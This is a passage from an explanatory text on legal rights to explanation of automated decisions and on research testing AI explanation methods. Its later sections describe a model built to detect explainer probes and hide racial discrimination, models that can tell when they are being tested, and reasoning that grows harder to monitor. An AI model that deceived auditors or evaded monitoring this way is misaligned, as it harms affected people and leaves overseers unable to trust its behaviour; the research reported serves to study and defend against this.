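The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

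The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that showed very good credit. Yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing her next challenge saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been assigned on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

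The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets European law for national courts, how much of this the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025 the judges ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. They based this partly on a comparison of translations. The article's word "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version and to "relevant" in the Romanian, and in English and German it can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges decided that the information must be all of these. They relied more on the purpose of the right, since people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Oxford reply had centred on Recital 71 not being binding, but the judges still used the recital to interpret Article 15.

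A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The company must give an explanation even when the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

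The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If the Vienna court confirmed that CK had received an explanation of a different calculation, the company would have to explain why that result differed from the one that lost her the contract. CK may not be able to check the new explanation herself, though. If a company says that an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

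The European judges considered a proposal to give CK the formula, which she might not have been able to read. The Houston teachers had the opposite problem, because they had readable accounts of the method but not the data and code. A person contesting a decision may need both a reason they can understand and a way to check it, and in Europe they may be able to check it only through an official.

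The ruling does not cover every automated score. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This largely prevents a credit agency from arguing that it only supplies a number and that the lender makes the decision. But a lender whose staff really weigh the score along with other evidence may still fall outside Article 22, and then the right that CK won does not clearly apply. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between her victory in Austria and the ruling, and as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, points out, the national court still had to decide the dispute.

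### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. It sorts AI systems by risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight sensitive areas, including assessing people's creditworthiness. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that someone made based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

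Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It would therefore apply when a bank employee reads a score and then refuses the loan. It applies only where European law does not already provide the same right, so after the 2025 ruling it will probably be used mainly for decisions in which a person took part. It does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, although they are also on the list.

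It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe advises that dates the amendment did not address are unchanged. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026, but it depends on a category of system whose legal definition does not apply until December 2027.

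Another provision makes the later date the realistic one. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act will apply to the companies running them only if the design changes significantly after that. This includes every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026. A bank that doesn't significantly change its system's design might never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An applicant could still argue that the annex names credit scoring clearly enough for the right to apply now. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives December 2027 for obligations concerning Annex III systems and does not mention Article 86, so a court may have to decide.

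The delay was mostly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies were supposed to follow, and that only one had been published by October 2026. The postponed rules include the supplier's duty to give its customers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. Without the supplier's information, a bank that buys its scoring software could be as unable to explain its decisions as Houston's school district was.

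### When an explanation is owed

The European rules leave open why some decisions should come with reasons and others need not. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, looked for an answer in the explanations already required of people. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they start from the fact that explaining a decision takes time. Hospitals make newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but do not ask the same of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more.

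They find that society usually expects an explanation when three conditions hold. First, the decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Second, knowing that the decision was wrong would have some value, such as compensation or a better decision next time. A casino, for example, cannot demand that a lucky gambler explain a roulette bet, since it could do nothing with the answer. Third, there is some reason to suspect an error, because the decision-maker used bad or forbidden information, the outcome makes no sense, or the decision-maker has an incentive to act badly.

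A refused loan clearly meets the first condition. It usually meets the second, because the applicant may be able to correct a mistake in her file, apply again with better finances, or bring a claim for discrimination. Whether it meets the third depends on what she knows. She has reason to suspect a mistake if she knows that the bank never looked at her credit record, or that it approved someone with the same finances, but she may have none if she knows only that it refused her.

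This need for evidence is the weakest part of the scheme for the people it is supposed to protect, because an applicant, like Loomis, rarely learns how similar people were judged. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that a serious injury can justify an explanation on weaker evidence. They also note that in American cases about jobs, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to make the decision-maker explain, but somebody has to collect those statistics first. Under the European rules, a person can ask for an explanation without showing any grounds for suspicion. This helps applicants who have no way of finding evidence, but it also obliges companies to explain many sound decisions.

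On the content of an explanation, they propose three questions, and think a useful answer must address at least one. What were the main factors? Would changing a particular factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same? A bank can answer all three without opening its model, by running it again on altered applications. Suppose it does so for an applicant it has refused, with these invented results:

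| Application | Income | Debts | Missed payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | €28,000 | €9,000 | 1 | Refused |
| Higher income | €34,000 | €9,000 | 1 | Approved |
| Lower debts | €28,000 | €4,000 | 1 | Refused |
| No missed payment | €28,000 | €9,000 | 0 | Refused |
| Lower debts and no missed payment | €28,000 | €4,000 | 0 | Approved |

Income was a main factor, and another €6,000 would have changed the result. The last row shows that a neighbour with the same income got a loan because he had smaller debts and had never missed a payment. Changing one factor at a time would miss this, because neither the debts nor the missed payment seems to matter until both change. A bank that tested each factor separately would correctly tell the applicant that her income was too low, but not that she could also qualify with smaller debts and no missed payment.

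The same procedure can catch a false explanation. The Harvard group treats the explanation as a separate, simpler rule that makes its own predictions. The explanation is faithful around this application if those predictions match the model's decisions for the application itself and for small changes to it. If the bank says it lends to anyone in her position who earns over €30,000, but the model still refuses her at €31,000, the explanation is wrong. A regulator could run such checks on many applications and require a bank's explanations to match its model in some minimum share of them.

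They conclude that AI can usually provide the explanations the law already demands from people. One reason they give for holding AI to a similar standard is that companies could otherwise avoid existing duties by handing decisions to software. Rerunning a model also reveals much less of a trade secret than publishing it. But the bank can rerun the decision only if it has kept the application and the version of the model it used. It also needs inputs that mean something to the applicant, such as income rather than single pixels in a photograph. Turning pixels into terms a person would use generally requires more training with labelled examples.

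It is harder to test whether a decision was discriminatory than whether it depended on income. If the model receives the applicant's race, the bank can change it and see whether the decision changes. Most lenders would leave race out, but a model may reconstruct it from other data, such as shopping habits, and nobody can check for this without knowing the applicants' race. The group therefore argued that the law must let companies collect this information for testing and forbid them from using it for anything else. The European Union moved some way towards this in its July 2026 amendment, which lets more of the organisations that build or use AI process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

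### Liability without reasons

Under strict liability, which American courts apply to some defective products, a manufacturer must pay for harm regardless of why it chose a poor design, and the injured person does not have to prove that it was careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that the law puts this burden on manufacturers because they have the money and expertise to inspect and test their products, and consumers generally do not.

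This has advantages when a driverless car swerves off an empty road. The passenger could recover damages even if no engineer ever worked out what the network had computed, and the manufacturer would still have good reason to find out, to avoid paying again. Hinton's proposal to judge AI by its performance fits this kind of law well.

Strict liability is poorly suited to refused loans. A crash causes harm whatever the reason for it, but a refusal is unlawful only if the bank had a bad reason or followed a bad procedure. Making the bank pay for every refusal would be absurd, so someone has to identify the wrongful ones. Statistics can help by showing, for instance, that a bank approves more men than women with the same finances, but they cannot show which of the refused women would have received a loan if the bank had treated men and women alike.

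The Harvard group also mentions mathematical proof as a third basis for trust. Proof works well for encryption and perhaps for counting votes, but not for loans, because people disagree about what makes a refusal fair.

### American state laws on frontier AI

The recent American state laws aimed at the largest AI developers deal instead with catastrophes. They apply to companies that build "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. As signed, it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

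A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier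 developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws owe more to alarm about powerful AI than the GDPR does, but explaining a model's decisions is not among their main requirements. In California, a developer's incident report must give the date, say why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can do all this without knowing why the model acted as it did. This is sensible if nobody can yet reliably explain such models, because a state that required explanations would get either none or plausible but unreliable ones.

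A company's main obligation is to keep the promises in its own framework, and modest promises are easier to keep. The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Under SB 53 as signed, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have to qualify under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Illinois's auditors may find weak compliance that a company would not report, but they will not start until 2028. The fines are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the main duties apply, while the GDPR's maximum for a company with €500 million in turnover is €20 million, or 4%.

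| Legal route | Who answers | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The company that makes the automated decision or decisive score | How it used a person's data to reach the result | Fines of up to 4% of turnover, court orders |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | Penalties that each country sets |
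| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | The injury, whatever its reasons | Damages |
| State frontier AI laws | Large AI developers | Following published safety frameworks, reporting incidents and, in Illinois, undergoing audits | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California |

One product can fall under several of these laws at once. If a European bank built its credit checks on a model from a Californian developer, the developer would be accountable to California for its precautions against catastrophe, and the bank would have to explain each fully automated refusal to the applicant. The bank could not use the model's complexity as an excuse, but it could rerun the application with a different income to see whether the decision changes, have a second program write an explanation, or go back to a simple formula that its staff can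 read.

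## Technical tests of explanation methods

Since the 2025 European ruling, a bank that uses a second program to explain its model's decisions has a legal reason to check that the explanations are faithful to the model. Researchers have tested the most popular explanation methods since 2018, and many of the results are discouraging. Some methods gave nearly the same explanation for a trained network as for one with random weights, and a dishonest company can rig others.

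### How LIME explains a decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the technique DARPA cited when it announced its programme. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) designed it to use only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the model's inner workings are secret. They reasoned that a short rule might describe fairly well how a deep network treats small changes to a single photograph, even though no short rule can describe how it treats every photograph.

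To explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME goes through five steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the "wolf" score.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

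The amounts in the last step are the explanation. In symbols, LIME solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\;\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *f* is the network, *G* is a family of simple models and *g* is one of them. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, with $\pi_x$ defining what counts as near, and Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is. The *g* with the smallest total is the explanation. For the imitation error, Ribeiro and colleagues used

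$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are still visible, *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. They let Ω rule out any formula that used more than a set number of patches.

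Suppose a network gives a photograph a "wolf" score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.20 when the snow is hidden, but only to 0.85 when the animal's face is hidden. These three scores fit the formula 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × face, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The much larger weight on snow shows that the network is mostly detecting snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves always stood on snow and the huskies never did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and afterwards 25 did. LIME can therefore expose a crude fault, at least when the fault is visible in a patch of the picture.

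Their other, less artificial example was a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts set aside for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. The high test score had concealed the problem because the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts.

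### Combinations that a simple formula misses

To measure how faithful LIME's explanations were, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten known words to judge a book or film review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. But such models can be understood without LIME, and deep networks have no list of correct reasons to compare its explanations with. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a network's behaviour can be too irregular, even across slight variations of one photograph, for any simple formula to describe it faithfully.

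A second invented network shows how this happens. Its "wolf" score is 0.9 when snow and trees are both visible and 0.1 otherwise. If all four possible copies count equally, the best-fitting formula is −0.1 + 0.4 × snow + 0.4 × trees.

| Snow | Trees | Network's score | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.1 | 0.3 |
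| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The formula is wrong by 0.2 in every row, and its last prediction is not a possible score. Someone who reads the two weights would conclude that snow alone makes "wolf" more likely, but snow has no effect by itself.

Counting distant copies less changes the answer but does not solve the problem. If the copy with both patches hidden counts for almost nothing, the formula can fit the other three rows exactly, with weights of 0.8 each and a constant of −0.7. The weight of snow has doubled, although the network is the same, because of σ, a setting that readers of the explanation are unlikely to know about.

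SHAP, a popular method from 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide a score among the features. Each feature receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model scores an image 0.9 if it contains both snow and trees, and 0.1 otherwise. Snow adds nothing if it comes before the trees and 0.8 if it comes after them, so snow and trees each receive 0.4. Added to the starting score of 0.1, these shares give the correct total of 0.9, but adding only snow's share gives 0.5, when the model would actually score snow alone at 0.1. A formula with a term for the combination, 0.1 + 0.8 × snow × trees, would be correct in every case. With 50 image patches, however, such a formula could need terms for 1,225 pairs, plus larger combinations, and few people could read the result.

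*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses the example of identifying a bee to show two effects that a single weight for each feature cannot capture. First, the effect of a change can depend on its size. A person who is told that an insect has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If told that it has three wings, the person assumes it has lost one, but if told that it has two, the person may decide it is a fly. Second, the effect of one feature can depend on another. The person would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of the number of legs depends on the number of wings.

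They compare LIME and similar methods to Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know where those limits are, but a person refused a loan does not know where an explanation stops being reliable and may mistake it for a description of the whole model. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the simple formula fits. In the example with snow and trees, an error of 0.2 in every row would be a useful warning.

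LIME also hides patches at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists random sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more altered copies would reduce the variation but take longer, and in 2016 LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one decision by a large image network. An applicant who asked a bank for its reasons twice and received two different answers could reasonably complain, even if both were roughly right.

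### Heat maps of networks that know nothing

For images, researchers often use heat maps, also known as saliency maps, which colour each pixel according to how much it seems to have mattered. The simplest kind is the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the picture and *S* is the network's score for a label. It measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Since raw gradients look noisy, researchers have invented many variations. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the layers, which produces much cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's late layers and marks a broad region.

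In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal.

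When the network's weights were randomized, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even after every weight was random. For a photograph of a small bird, they still showed a neat outline of the bird. An edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without a neural network, produced very similar pictures. People find such a map convincing because they already know that the bird is the important part of the photograph.

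Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients over a series of faded versions of the picture. With random weights, their maps still looked like the bird, but whether a given pixel counted for or against the label was essentially random. The multiplication explains much of the resemblance. Where the background is black, the pixel values are zero and the map is blank whatever the gradient is, so the object's shape always remains visible.

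In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. The team compared this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a scan stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

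*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the earlier tests depends on the task. Its tests used pictures containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with separate networks trained to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the object the network had learned to recognise and differed visibly from its maps for a random network. A picture with only one object may be a poor test, because a good map and a mere outline look alike. But the original failures occurred on ordinary photographs, the kind people use these methods on. A method that is faithful on only some pictures is hard to rely on when nobody knows the correct map for a new one.

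### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same decision, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

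The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. One of their measures was feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\,\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)\,|}{k}$$

High agreement on this measure can mean little when the data have few features. The COMPAS data had seven, and the measure compared each method's top five. Any two sets of five share at least three features, so the lowest possible agreement is 0.6, and random choices would average about 0.71. Stricter measures, which also considered the order of the features and whether each counted for or against the prediction, showed more disagreement. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders.

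Disagreement was worse for text. When the team compared each method's 11 most important words in news reports, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of them in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

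Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while LIME measures the effect of removing something entirely. In the bee example, losing one wing changes nothing and losing two changes the answer, so a method that tested small changes would rank wings low and one that tested large changes would rank them high. Someone with a clear question could use this difference to choose a method. But when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to having no idea.

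When explanation methods disagree, a company can choose the most flattering explanation. If one method ranks an applicant's postcode as the main factor in a bank's decision and another ranks her income first, the bank can report the second and truthfully say it used a standard tool.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company can also build a model to deceive the method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, took advantage of the altered copies that both methods use. For data about people, LIME makes copies by adding random noise to every value, which can give a defendant a fractional number of past offences. Such copies rarely look like real people, and the team trained a detector to tell them apart. Their program, *e*, then treats the two groups differently:

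$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The discriminatory model *f* rated every African American defendant in the COMPAS data as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The harmless model ψ used a made-up feature with no connection to race. Real defendants got decisions from *f*, based only on race, while LIME and SHAP mostly received answers from ψ. Slack and colleagues report that the standard versions of both methods did not flag race as important. The trick resembles the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over.

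A regulator who reruns altered loan applications could fall for the same trick. The trick is harder to carry out if the alterations are realistic, since an application with €6,000 more income looks like any other. Comparing a program's decisions on real people of different races, as ProPublica did in Florida, would defeat the trick completely. A program that decides by race alone produces extremely unequal results, which the comparison would reveal without any explanation of how the program works.

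### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who had objected to DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability, argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. She made the case in a 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so people could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether their own decision is one of those.

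An explanation that matches a model's answers can still be wrong about how the model reaches them, because two formulas can agree while using different information. Where race and past arrests are correlated, for instance, a formula based on one can imitate a model based on the other. Rudin also criticises heat maps for showing which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are almost identical.

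Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate the best interpretable models are. She thinks companies seldom do this partly because they can charge for a secret formula more easily than for three short rules. Her team found that a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

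The pneumonia model that exposed the misleading pattern about asthma is a good example of what she wants. It belongs to a family that Weld and Bansal describe with the formula

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The constant β₀ is a starting value for the risk *y*. Each function *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, *x*ⱼ, changes that risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, so the model can handle combinations such as snow and trees. A doctor could inspect each of the pneumonia model's 56 components on a graph. The curve for age jumped at 86 and dropped after 100, perhaps because doctors treated patients less aggressively at 86 and more aggressively after 100. A doctor could also remove the dangerous error by setting the effect of asthma to zero, though this would not show how much asthma really raises the risk.

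Models of this kind performed about as well as neural networks on problems with a moderate number of meaningful facts, which include most credit and parole decisions. The reply to Rudin is that many problems do not fit this description. A pixel means nothing by itself, so no readable set of curves over pixels will recognise a leopard. Weld and Bansal caution that interpretable models may be less accurate than deep networks. No existing interpretable model can hold a conversation or write software as the leading language models do.

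For images, Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a particular kind of beak or wing. A person can see which parts the network matched, although a deep network still determines what counts as similar. Her argument against black boxes is strongest for decisions about loans, bail and parole, where the inputs are already named facts and the person affected may want to dispute them. A company that insists on using a black box for these decisions ought to show that it gains something by doing so.

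### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it makes someone play better. An early study of AlphaZero looked for concepts that people already knew. Using many positions, researchers fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside the network whether a concept was present. The probes often succeeded, although AlphaZero had learned without human games. However, a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use to choose its moves.

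Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, and searched for it by solving

$$\min \lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

The vector *v* represents concept *c* in layer *l*. Keeping the sum of its entries' absolute values small makes the concept simple, with most entries at zero. For plans that span several moves, the constraints require positions on the line AlphaZero preferred to score higher on the concept than positions on lines it rejected.

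The search produced many candidate concepts, which the team filtered twice. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if they could teach it to another AI program that had not learned it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the side of the board away from the attack, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead capture a pawn on the side where the attack is under way.

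All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions to example positions. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The sample was very small. The team also compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice with this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that people can learn from a superhuman program's unfamiliar moves, rather than only admire them as commentators did with move 37.

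The players learned from examples, without a verbal description of the concepts. A program could teach the same way even if its judgement were bad. Loan officers who studied enough refusals could probably learn to predict a bank's model without finding out whether the refusals were justified.

### Reading networks in 2026

Much recent research tries to interpret a network's internal workings directly, rather than only approximating its behaviour from outside. One of the main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large set. Dario Amodei hoped that features found through this kind of work would lead to something like a medical scan for AI.

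Hopes for a full scan have faded at two leading laboratories. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary that calls the whole approach a failure. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the same team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical safety problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A simple comparison of the model's internal numbers on different prompts was useful in that work, which did not require a nearly complete understanding of the model.

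Newer tools have the same problem that Adebayo and colleagues found with heat maps. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene in a network's calculations can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found signs that the salmon's brain was responding to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. If several quite different explanations fit the same evidence equally well, more data of the same kind will not show which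 is correct.

Another test of an explanation method is whether it is useful, and Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, think the field has too rarely passed it. They cite a benchmark in which instructing a language model, or training it further, often controlled its behaviour better than tools based on its internals. They also list successes, including a team that traced which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got better results than any earlier method while using only 33% of the original data. That is good evidence that the tracing method had identified real problems in the data, since a plausible but false account would be unlikely to improve the robot.

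Anthropic researchers Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the "Jacobian lens", which translates a language model's internal numbers into the words they are likely to lead to. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". The lens averages gradients over many places in many texts. Some places contribute mostly noise, so the new version sorts them into groups and largely discards the worst groups. In the team's tests, it revealed intermediate steps like "Texas" more reliably than the old version. It is still a linear approximation, as LIME is. The researchers asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

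On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models in operation. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Amodei's goal for 2027 still looks some way off.

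Lindsey argues that explaining models from their internal numbers is becoming urgent because models are writing down less of what they compute. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies have relied on reading it to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

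Orgad and colleagues point out that most of these explanation methods require a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models generally keep private. Most outsiders therefore can't use them on those models. A bank that rents such a model to assess loans can only alter an application, run it again and compare the answers, which is essentially what LIME did in 2016.

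## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if someone can act on it. In experiments, people say they want explanations of AI decisions, but many would give them up for a more accurate system. People given explanations often accept more of the AI's advice, including, in several studies, more of its bad advice. Researchers have hardly tested whether explanations help anyone hold a company or an official to account.

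### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only recommended them. In a later study, the team varied the circumstances of the same decision and found that people cared more about explanation when the stakes were high and when a resource, such as a vaccine, was scarce.

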